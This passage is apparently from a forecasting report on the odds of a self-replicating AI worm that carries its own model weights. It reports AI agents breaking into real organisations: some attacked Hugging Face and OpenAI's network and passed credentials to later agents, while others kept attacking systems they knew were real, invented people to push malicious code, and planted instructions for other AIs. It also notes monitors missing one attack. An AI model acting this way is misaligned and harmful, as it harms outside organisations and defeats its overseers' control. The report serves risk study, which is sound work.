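Botnet operators already earn money by selling access to infected devices for other attacks, and an AI model running at full load could draw attention to those devices. The main advantage of putting the model on the boxes is that the worm would survive without a server. That may not appeal to the people who now control the most boxes, but it would appeal to someone who wants the worm to be hard to stop, or who wants to show that it can be done, as Cabir's creators did.

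量子位 suggests that internet providers would notice a TV box moving gigabytes of data, but this seems optimistic for downloads. At one byte per parameter, each box's share of the 26-billion-parameter model is about 1.7 GB, less than many people use to stream a film. A box that uploaded that much, or exchanged small messages with 14 strangers' boxes around the clock, would be more suspicious. The UK has banned weak default passwords on new connected devices, but this does little about the old boxes in people's homes.

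### What the critics objected to

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, objected on X that the AI models had neither copied themselves nor hacked anything, and had shown no agency of their own. According to Nolan, Kurtzer's reasons were that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and the researchers had deliberately left the target machines open. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

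The complaint about agency matters for an escape but not for a worm that a person releases, because that person can write both the instructions and the software that launches each new copy. The worm's success then depends on whether that software can keep working on captured machines after release.

Kurtzer is right that the test involved no hacking, and we can infer very little about a typical home network from the 4-in-5 success rate. The open port is a plausible assumption, though, because many cheap TV boxes come with this debugging port open, and Kimwolf spread largely through it. Home routers normally block outsiders from reaching the port, so a worm would still need a way into each home, as Kimwolf's operators did.

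His claim that the tests showed no self-replication is the hardest to answer. GLM-5.2 copied Llama 3.1 8B, which had no part in directing the attack, rather than itself. Zhou and Freeman can reply that they claimed only that small models may soon be capable of replicating, and that other researchers had already watched Qwen3.6-27B copy itself across rented GPU machines. But in their tests, no directing model ran on the TV boxes and spread to more of them. Until someone demonstrates this, the claim about household devices depends on combining results from different models on different hardware and extrapolating a trend.

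## AI-driven attacks outside the laboratory

No weight-carrying worm appears to have been publicly confirmed in the wild by 6 December 2026. On 16 October the security company Red Code noted, in *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), that Anthropic's experiments did not show a fully autonomous AI worm operating in the wild. Similar statements are scarcer for November and early December, so the evidence for that period is weaker. The first report of a real worm could also be a technical bulletin that few newspapers notice. Before treating the count as still zero, a forecaster should check recent publications from security firms and national cyber agencies.

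AI agents have broken into real organisations, and some of these attacks are well documented. The documented cases show what agents will do without being told to, how quickly victims notice, and who can stop an attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. The counts below are approximate because most transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes.

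Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep off the internet and isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which would make many of the tasks impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

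On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of the impossible tasks found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. When agents had little budget left, others recruited them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing.

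The agents worked out early on how to produce the flags. They kept going because they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to read data from the company's servers and then to run commands on them. The share of agents on the message board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, and about 700 joined in all. METR found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on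 41 Hugging Face servers and went from controlling part of one machine to administrator-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours.

The attack had largely subsided before anyone deliberately stopped it. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

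Agents then turned to OpenAI's own research network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its clusters. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate. The company linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and began blocking the test. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and inference of the main model.

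OpenAI could have acted much sooner. Some of its staff had noticed agents using an earlier message board in late May, and on 27 June its on-call responders decided they didn't need to stop a similar test. But once OpenAI understood the problem, it could shut down every agent without asking anyone else, because all the models ran on its own computers.

OpenAI's public timeline does not show that any model was copied. None of its 16 events involves moving a model's weights, and the program that agents left on Hugging Face's servers only relayed commands and results. However, on 19 July agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access there. As with the Toronto worm's stolen passwords, information left behind may help a new copy regain access even after every running copy has been removed.

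### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a model broke into real organisations' systems in six of them. Four of the six runs involved attacks on the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases of similar severity, according to a later assessment by Anthropic.

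All four incidents began as hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left access open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In all four runs, it recognised that the company's systems were real but continued. An internal research model broke into another organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the case from earlier points.

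In the incident most like a worm, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, none of which the model had chosen. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get into the company's database. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package. As Anthropic describes it, the package stole credentials but did not copy itself, so it did not spread from those 15 systems to others.

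This run also provides some evidence about whether agents could pay for their own computing power. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, and the providers it tried first required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for one, including searching for cryptocurrency, and they all failed. The difficulty of obtaining money and identities delayed a very capable model until it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, after which it no longer needed either to register.

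Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. It later put more blame on the models, particularly Mythos 5, which kept saying that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise with similar features, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

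Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents being run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

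In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. An agent also tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One agent left accounts and notes online that agents in later runs found and used. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had already gone on for three days.

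### Criminals, states and hosted models

Unlike in the cases above, some people have deliberately used hosted models to attack outsiders. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that Russian state hackers had used malware called PROMPTSTEAL in Ukraine. It used a hosted Qwen model to write the commands it would run. Google also described PROMPTFLUX, malware that used Google's own model, Gemini, to rewrite its code. PROMPTFLUX tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, but the model stayed on Google's servers. Google considered the malware experimental and disabled the assets linked to it.

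Newer malware is less dependent on any one provider. CLOSEDQUORUM, described in TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action, and can keep operating if it loses one of them. If such malware needed only one of four services, and each provider independently had a 50% chance of blocking it in a given week, the chance of all four blocking it that week would be about 6%. In practice, the providers would probably act together once researchers had published a warning.

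Malware can call a hosted model instead of carrying its own model weights. An attacker who fears losing access to one hosted model can add more providers, which is much easier than finding victims with suitable GPUs. If that works well enough, few criminals will have a practical reason to build a worm that carries its own weights.

In February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release an altered version of the coding package cline that also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent program, on victims' machines. The altered version was available for about eight hours. This is the near miss that Lemmer-Webber cites. Her figure of about 4,000 machines may be a little high if it counts downloads, because one machine can download a package more than once.

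According to Air and colleagues, a working copy needs a harness, model weights and a prompt telling it to spread. The attacker supplied only the harness, OpenClaw, which normally uses a hosted model through an account that the user sets up. All the victims also got OpenClaw from the same altered release, not from one another. An attacker could have made the package spread from developer to developer, as Shai-Hulud does, but it would still have needed a model running somewhere.

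The table compares the cases by the features that matter for a weight-carrying worm.

| Case | Where the model ran | Did anything copy itself? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's computers | No, but agents passed on notes and credentials | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face locked out the rest; OpenAI shut down the models |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Hosted compute for evaluations | No, but one package ran on 15 systems | PyPI removed the package; one model stopped itself |
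| UK institute | Hosted compute for evaluations | No, but later agents reused accounts | The institute ended all the runs |
| PROMPTFLUX | Google's servers | The malware tried to, without the model | Google disabled the assets linked to it |
| cline | Nowhere, unless the user connected a model | No | The altered version was available for about eight hours |

### How these cases should change a forecast

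The incidents at the labs should mostly affect the estimated probability that an escaped AI starts a worm. For that to happen, an agent has to attack outsiders without being told to, install a model on a machine it has captured, and produce copies that keep spreading. Suppose that before July 2026 a forecaster gave these steps probabilities of 20%, 5% and 10% for the coming year, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened. The chance of all three was then 0.1%. The incidents justify raising the first probability to nearly 100%, which raises the total fivefold, to about 0.5%. More evidence of break-ins can't raise the total much further unless it also raises the probability of one of the other two steps.

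So far there is little such evidence. If the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's four incidents and the UK institute's are counted as six episodes, no agent is known to have installed a model on a captured machine in any of them. Laplace's rule would then give a one in eight chance of this happening in the next episode. That is probably too high, because the agents' tasks gave them little reason to copy themselves. They were looking for flags, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents.

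One counterargument is that agents working on impossible tasks started collecting resources useful for almost any purpose. OpenAI found that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and sought credentials and access for the group. Agents also took over a sandbox rented by another company's customer and used it as a base for later attacks. More computing power would be similarly useful. But the agent that started the main message board handed its research to a newer agent with more budget and did not look for hardware of its own. As long as hosted compute is plentiful, passing on notes is an easier way to continue a task than installing a model.

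The break-ins also provide evidence about real targets, which the laboratory studies could not. Anthropic says its models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Its internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's application. If a worm captured one machine for every 9,000 targets it scanned, and the same share of captured machines had GPUs as in the Toronto network, it would have to scan about 60,000 targets for each new GPU host. A program can scan that many addresses quickly, though the scanning would attract attention. The estimate is very rough because it comes from one run, in which the model wasn't trying to capture as many machines as possible.

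People who want to release a worm may soon have access to the skill shown in the Hugging Face attack. Experts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) expected open models to be capable of a similar attack within months, and OpenAI also expects them to catch up soon.

A worm could use that skill only on machines that can run such a model, and the attack took a lot of inference. Many of the transcripts METR studied were millions of tokens long. At the speed Zhou and Freeman measured, a model split across 15 TV boxes would need about 88 days to write three million tokens. Much of each transcript is text the model read, which takes less time, but an attack on this scale is still far beyond such devices. The forecast for household devices should therefore change much less than the forecast for GPU servers.

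The labs' response, by contrast, lowers the estimate for escape. OpenAI is isolating its tests more strictly and restricting access to weights. Anthropic says that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, although separate monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Similar incidents may therefore be less frequent under the new controls than they were before.

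Even specialists did not expect the July attack. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators described it as a major warning shot that might be the last. Their surprise is a reason to be less certain about what agents will do next, but it does not by itself justify expecting a worm soon.

### What the absence of sightings can show

A worm may have spread without anyone recognising it. How much the lack of sightings should lower that probability depends on how good defenders are at finding one. Let *w* be the probability, before considering the lack of sightings, that a worm has already spread, and *d* the chance that someone would have publicly identified it by now. With no sighting, the probability that one has spread becomes

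*w*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *wd*).

If *w* is 10%, the result varies a lot with *d*.

| Chance that someone would have identified the worm (*d*) | Probability that one has spread, after no sighting |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |

The incidents give some idea of *d*. Hugging Face detected its intrusion within days, with help from AI models that sort through security alerts. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack but not which model the system used, and thought it might have been either hosted or open-weight. Outsiders couldn't rule out an attacker running its own weights until OpenAI came forward five days later.

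The two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the break-ins. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, although it had the transcripts.

A weight-carrying worm should be easier to identify than these attacks, because an investigator who looked would probably find the model file. But many owners wouldn't look. Someone who finds a GPU running at full load might assume that a criminal is mining cryptocurrency and wipe the machine. Infected machines that send their prompts to a captured GPU host would have no model file to find. False alarms are also possible, since a security company at first took PromptLock, a university prototype, for real criminal malware.

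The chance that somebody identifies a worm also depends on how many machines it infects. If each infected server independently has a 1% chance of leading to identification, about 300 infected servers would give a 95% chance that somebody identifies the worm. Few owners ever inspect a TV box, so the chance per box might be only 0.01%, and it would then take about 30,000 boxes to reach 95%. These rates are guesses, but they show why the lack of sightings is good evidence against a large worm on servers and much weaker evidence against one on household devices.

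The lack of reported AI worms lets a forecaster be fairly sure that no large one is spreading through company networks. It is very little evidence against a worm that infected a few dozen machines over several generations and then died out. Such a worm would still meet the definition of the event, so the event may already have happened.

Delays in detection and disclosure also make recent months less informative than earlier ones. A worm released in November 2026 could easily have been unknown to the public on 6 December. A forecaster applying Laplace's rule should therefore count each of the most recent months without a reported worm as less than a full month.

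## Surveys, markets and public predictions

Laboratory tests and incidents leave a wide range of possible odds, so a forecaster may want to know what other people expect. Published predictions range from "months away" to doubts that criminals would bother with an AI worm. Most are about something other than a worm that carries its own model weights in the wild. The closest match is a question on a betting site, where the odds stood at 82% but only 18 people had placed bets.

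### The GovAI survey

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 on average. Some were cybersecurity experts, chosen because they were easy to reach. The rest were superforecasters, people with very good records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters but only four experts took part in a second wave in December and January.

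Respondents considered two scenarios. In the first, AI stops improving. In the second, a study at the end of 2025 finds that the best AI models enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. Anyone can also download such a model without safeguards. The survey's rough estimate is that there are 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled hackers, so at least 2,500 people would gain this ability.

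| Median answer in the first wave | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a data-damaging worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026, if AI stops improving | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, if many hackers can write elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms in 2026, if AI stops improving | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if many hackers can write elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |
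| Year in which AI will give hackers this ability | 2031 | 2029 |

With so few experts, one or two changes of mind could move their median a lot. The damage totals are even less reliable, because they depend heavily on tiny probabilities. Both groups' median estimate for the chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion was about one in a thousand, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage. Few people can reliably tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. Halstead and Righetti found the totals for the first scenario implausible, since past worms imply something closer to $1 billion a year.

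Neither scenario matches what has happened in 2026. AI has kept improving, but nobody has shown that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers can now write elite exploits. The respondents' odds for actual conditions in 2026 would presumably fall between their odds for the two scenarios. If the year ends without a $10 billion worm, that will be weak evidence about which group was right, because even a 41% forecast implies a 59% chance of no such worm.

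### Dates that soon looked too late

The years in the last row of the table come from the report's summary. Its main text gives 2032 and 2030. Either way, Halstead and Righetti think the dates now look conservative, because Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026, less than a year after the respondents gave their forecasts. Anthropic had asked both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos to write exploits for the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181.

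Even so, the ability may not have arrived. Anthropic's own experts got these results with a large computing budget, and no single exploit they described had every feature of an elite one. For example, one attack needed no click and gave full control of the machine, but it worked only on FreeBSD, which few servers use. When Halstead and Righetti wrote, Anthropic had not released Mythos publicly without strong safeguards. They say only that an open-weight model of the same strength might meet their condition.

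Respondents to another survey made a similar mistake. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* concludes that 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters significantly underestimated AI progress when they expected AI to reach certain biological capabilities no earlier than 2030. These are only two surveys, but both suggest that such groups' dates for new capabilities should be earlier. They don't show whether the same people also misjudge what attackers will do with a capability, which matters just as much for forecasting a worm.

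### Why the survey is about a different worm

Halstead and Righetti excluded worms that can rewrite themselves, so their question would not cover the Toronto worm or most designs for a weight-carrying worm. They also asked about people who release destructive worms on purpose, not about AI systems that escape. Such a release and an AI worm could each happen without the other, so the 41% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability of an AI worm.

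Part of the method is still useful. Halstead and Righetti divided attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class *i*, they multiplied the chance that its members are capable of an attack by the chance that at least one of them is willing, which gives *p*ᵢ. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₅).

If each class had a 10% chance of being capable and a 50% chance of including somebody willing, each *p*ᵢ would be 5% and the total would be about 23%. A forecaster could use the same structure for a weight-carrying worm, but would have to re-estimate capability because the skills are different. Willingness might change too. Someone who would never wipe a hospital's files might release a harmless worm out of curiosity. A criminal might see no reason to add a model.

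The respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly the less skilled attackers. Several doubted that giving defenders a model four months early would be enough, and some argued that releasing its weights afterward would cancel much of the benefit.

### Betting on self-replication

Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* is a market on whether an AI system will replicate itself on the open internet before 2030. Manifold users bet with play money called mana (Ṁ), and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. The market's rules are fairly close to the event defined at the start, since they require autonomous spread to at least 50 devices and allow both release and escape.

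The price on Manifold was 82% in both January and April 2025. Over those roughly three months, the number of traders rose from 17 to 18 and total trading rose from Ṁ2,410 to Ṁ2,415. The site gives each new user Ṁ1,000, so three new users could have placed all the bets with their free allowance.

Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That average covers the whole site, including busy markets on elections, and is a poor guide to a market with 18 traders. Halstead and Righetti cite a 2026 study suggesting that a small number of skilled traders account for most of the accuracy of prediction markets, and a market this small may not have any of them. For comparison, Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* found that on Kalshi and Polymarket, which use real money, the median market on risks such as wars and bank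 failures had $82,000 of trading.

The rules may also push the price up a little, because traders who bet on a worm get paid as soon as one appears, while those who bet against it may have to wait until 2030. The 82% dates from before the break-in experiments and the Hugging Face attack of 2026, so it isn't a current estimate.

An older Manifold market, *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?*, resolved no. It had 108 traders and about Ṁ14,000 in trading volume. A yes required an AI model to run on each of three computers in a chain, against the owners' wishes, and laboratory demonstrations did not count. The result is some evidence against forecasts of a very early worm, but the open-weight models of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

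Other questions are about different events. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* concerns an incident causing more than $100 million in damage in 2026, which need not involve replication. Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) concerns capability. Metaculus users submit forecasts without betting. The site also hosts the original version of the question about self-replication before 2030, *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, which had no forecasts in January 2025.

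| Question | Date | Forecast | People | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication on the open internet before 2030 (Manifold) | January 2025 | 82% | 17 | Ṁ2,410 |
| The same | April 2025 | 82% | 18 | Ṁ2,415 |
| AI spreads through malware before 2025 (Manifold) | Closed | No | 108 | Ṁ14,000 |
| Loss of control costing over $100 million in 2026 (Manifold) | May 2026 | 25% | 26 | Ṁ3,000 |
| First model capable of self-replication (Metaculus) | February 2025 | 5 November 2026 | 2 | None |
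| The same | July 2025 | 13 May 2026 | 3 | None |

The last date was the median of only three people's forecasts, and it had moved by almost six months since February, when there were two forecasters. That makes it less impressive than it looks next to May 2026, when Air and colleagues published their study of self-copying models. In Metaculus's February figures, the middle half of the distribution ran from December 2025 to October 2027, which better shows how unsure the forecasters were.

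### Lemmer-Webber's reasons

Lemmer-Webber based her prediction of 5 March 2026 on recent events. One of the new OpenClaw-type AI agents had published an attack on an open-source developer, and a campaign called hackerbot-claw had targeted software projects. An attacker had then altered the cline package, after hiding instructions in a title that an AI tool for reviewing proposed code changes followed. She expected the next attacker to give the installed agents instructions as well.

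She thought the worm would be hard to detect, because a language model can respond differently each time. She also expected it to later spread beyond open-source software, including to systems whose owners never chose to use AI agents.

The argument is strong on how such a worm would get into systems and spread, which Shai-Hulud, a conventional worm, demonstrated again two months later. It is weaker on what would keep the model running. A developer who uses AI coding tools may well have an account with a model provider, which the worm could use until the provider blocked it.

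*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent can replicate by copying the few text files that make up its identity. This is far easier than moving a model's weights, but it makes each copy more dependent on outside services.

Lemmer-Webber has a professional interest, since she advocates a security method called capability security through her work at Spritely. But she wrote that this method can help "only so much", and her main advice, to stop relying on AI coding and review tools, doesn't directly earn Spritely any money.

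### What the scenarios assumed

*AI 2027*, a detailed story about rapid AI progress published in 2025, is often mentioned in discussions of rogue AI. In its entry for January 2027, a fictional model called Agent-2 could survive and replicate by itself if it escaped, but no mass escape follows. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* contrasts *AI 2027* with several other scenarios in which AIs replicate freely over the cloud.

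*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is a scenario that branches off from the original AI 2027 story in mid-2026. A developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model, and people send out copies with instructions to replicate, often with some cryptocurrency to get started. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027. About 70% of the November copies exist to earn money, and they spend most of it on more computing power. This is closer to METR's model of agents that rent their hardware than to a worm.

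The population would have to double about every eight days to grow from a single copy at the start of July to 100,000 by mid-November. Reaching that number would be easier if many people launched copies. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a population close to that size. Secrecy is an unlikely explanation, because in the story governments around the world are already forming teams to hunt down the copies.

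The scenario was more accurate about capability. It dated the first model able to replicate over the cloud to early 2026, and in May Air and colleagues reported that Qwen3.6-27B had copied itself across rented machines that the researchers had prepared. The scenario's main error seems to have been the assumption that many people would quickly turn this ability into working, self-supporting agents.

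Scenarios also aren't predictions that every event will happen on the stated date. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* was meant to start a debate about rogue AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in January 2026 that his group's expected dates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the group then expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s. By November its views had changed again. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Specialists' dates can move by several years within eleven months, so any single date from them should carry a wide margin of error.

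### Experts who expect simpler tools

Some security experts have argued that criminals don't need an AI worm. Around 2024, the business publication Raconteur interviewed several of them about Morris II. Max Heinemeyer of the security company Darktrace thought that generative AI was still too erratic for criminals to rely on, and that they would use it to improve existing attacks, such as fraudulent emails. Etay Maor of Cato Networks had seen criminal groups trying to recruit machine-learning specialists, but said they were going after easier gains first.

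Heinemeyer also pointed out that police forces everywhere would pursue whoever released such a worm. He considered states the more likely source and thought they might already have built one in secret. He expected a state to hesitate to use it, because defenders would develop protection once they had seen it.

The claim about erratic models has held up poorly. Two years later, the Toronto worm ran for a week at a time without human help. The claim about easier gains has held up much better, since the criminals and state hackers in the documented cases mostly use hosted models. One trader on Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* made the same economic argument for a late date.

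However, this argument applies only to people who want money. Halstead and Righetti count only about a quarter of the seventeen major worms as clearly released for profit, and at least some of the others came from people showing off. Heinemeyer's point about single use is also less convincing for an AI worm, because no single patch would stop it.

Heinemeyer and Maor both played down the threat, even though they work for companies that sell security products and might have a reason to exaggerate it. Neither gave a probability or a date for a worm. Ben Nassi, one of the researchers who built Morris II, said only that it was too soon to estimate the threat.

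### How much of the disagreement is real

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Number given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the GovAI survey | Destructive worm costing $10 billion or more | End of 2026 | 41%, if many hackers can write elite exploits |
| Traders on Manifold | AI system copies itself to 50 or more devices | End of 2029 | 82% |
| Lemmer-Webber | AI agent worm in open-source software | "Months" | None |
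| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Agents replicate, mostly on rented computers | November 2026 | About 100,000 copies |
| Heinemeyer and Maor | Criminals choose easier attacks for now | None | None |

Few of the predictions in this table contradict each other. Someone could expect an agent worm in open-source software within months, think that most criminals will stick to fraudulent emails, and doubt that anything will cause $10 billion in damage. Headlines can also be compatible with different forecasts. When Clark announced in August 2026 that self-replicating AI viruses "are here", he was describing the Toronto prototype, so a reader could believe him and still think that a worm in the wild was years away.

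Different deadlines explain much of the remaining difference between the forecasts. If the Manifold traders considered a worm equally likely in every month from April 2025 to the end of 2029, their 82% corresponds to about 3% a month, or 30% a year. The base rate calculated earlier was about 17% for the next year, so the gap over the same twelve months is between 30% and 17%.

The time that has already passed also narrows the difference. After 20 months without a confirmed worm, a constant risk of 3% a month would leave a 67% chance of one in the period up to 2030. The yearly count behind the 17% estimate gives 38% for the next three years. A difference remains, but the bets of 18 people using play money are weak evidence for moving far from the base rate, especially as the traders may have expected most of the risk to come late in the decade.

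Almost none of these forecasters had much to lose if they were wrong, which is another reason for caution. Halstead and Righetti paid participants for their time but could not reward accuracy, since most of the questions depended on hypothetical conditions. A blogger who warns of a worm gets credit if one appears and is rarely asked about it otherwise, and few people who expect no worm write posts saying so. Published predictions therefore probably lean towards early dates. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its projection for household devices, because it sells access to closed models and the warning concerned open-weight ones. The projection may still be right, but this is a reason to rely more on the measurements than on the framing.

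The remaining disagreement is mainly about motive. Lemmer-Webber and the *Rogue Replication Timeline* assume that once such an attack is possible, somebody will soon try it. Heinemeyer and Maor expect attackers to keep using whatever is cheapest and most reliable. Better models alone will not settle this, because they make it easier to build a worm that carries its own model weights but also make simpler attacks more profitable.

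## Milestones still to be reached and a worked probability

A forecaster can turn this evidence into a probability by listing what has to happen before a worm spreads, checking how much of it has happened, and estimating the chance of the rest. The milestones below are in rough order, though some could happen out of sequence.

| Milestone | Observable test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
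| Full replication on a test network | In a single run, an agent finds its own targets, breaks in and installs its model, and the copies do the same | Nearly: separate experiments cover every part, but none combines them |
| The controlling model runs on the compromised machines | Copies keep attacking without calling a model anywhere else | Reached on rented GPU servers; not on household devices |
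| Success against maintained systems with active defenders | The worm spreads through a patched, monitored network while staff remove copies | No known published test |
| A model small enough for common hardware | The whole cycle works on gaming PCs or household devices | Close for gaming PCs, but untested; not reached for household devices |
| Several generations in the wild | Investigators find the worm and its model on unrelated owners' machines and trace several generations | No confirmed case |
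| Growth that outpaces removal | The number of infected machines keeps rising for weeks while owners clean them | No confirmed case |

Only the second milestone has clearly been reached, and the agents were unreliable at it. In most of their chain experiments, Air and colleagues used their own software to start each new attack. When they left this step to the agents, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in only 2 of 32 runs.

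Gaming PCs may be the next machines the worm could run on. Air and colleagues point out that Qwen3.6-27B is below Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion parameters for a top consumer graphics card. But they ran it on a data-centre GPU, so nobody knows how much slower or less reliable the worm would be on a home machine. Zhou and Freeman wrote that small replicators on household devices "may be possible soon after" the end of 2026.

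The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a published test against active defenders, and researchers have a good reason not to run one. A worm needs some ability to hide if it is to survive a security team, and Guan and colleagues deliberately left that out because it would help criminals. They plan to publish their test network and let vetted researchers request access to the worm, so someone else may test it against defenders. In 2025, the AI Security Institute also named realistic tests of the whole process as a next step. But a team whose worm succeeded might tell only governments, so the lack of a published result is weak evidence that a worm would fail.

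### Four probabilities for the next twelve months

Four things have to happen for the world to learn of a weight-carrying worm by December 2027. A capable model has to fit on hosts that a worm can reach, someone or something has to release the worm, the worm has to sustain itself for several generations, and somebody has to recognise it. The table gives three illustrative sets of probabilities for these steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

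| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable model fits on available hosts | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Someone or something releases it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| It sustains itself for several generations | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Somebody recognises it | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| All four | 1% | 13% | 45% |

The first input is high even in the low set, because a model that runs on one GPU could already copy itself in May 2026. AI agents are also improving quickly. Air and colleagues cite an estimate by METR that the length of task agents can complete doubles about every four months, which would make it eight times as long after a year. The main reason for doubt is that real machines with suitable GPUs may be much harder to reach and break into than the laboratory targets.

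Whether anyone releases such a worm depends mostly on human decisions. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) cites an espionage campaign from September 2025, probably backed by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. This shows that at least one capable group was willing to let agents do most of an attack. But the group used Anthropic's hosted model, which supports the view that attackers with access to a good hosted model have little reason to supply their own model.

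The third input has the least evidence behind it, because no experiment has measured how long copies survive. The 0.4 is the probability that a worm spreads for several generations, which it can do with a reproduction number below 1 if it starts from enough copies. A forecast that requires copies to spread faster than they are removed would need a lower figure. Halving it to 0.2 would lower the overall probability to about 6%.

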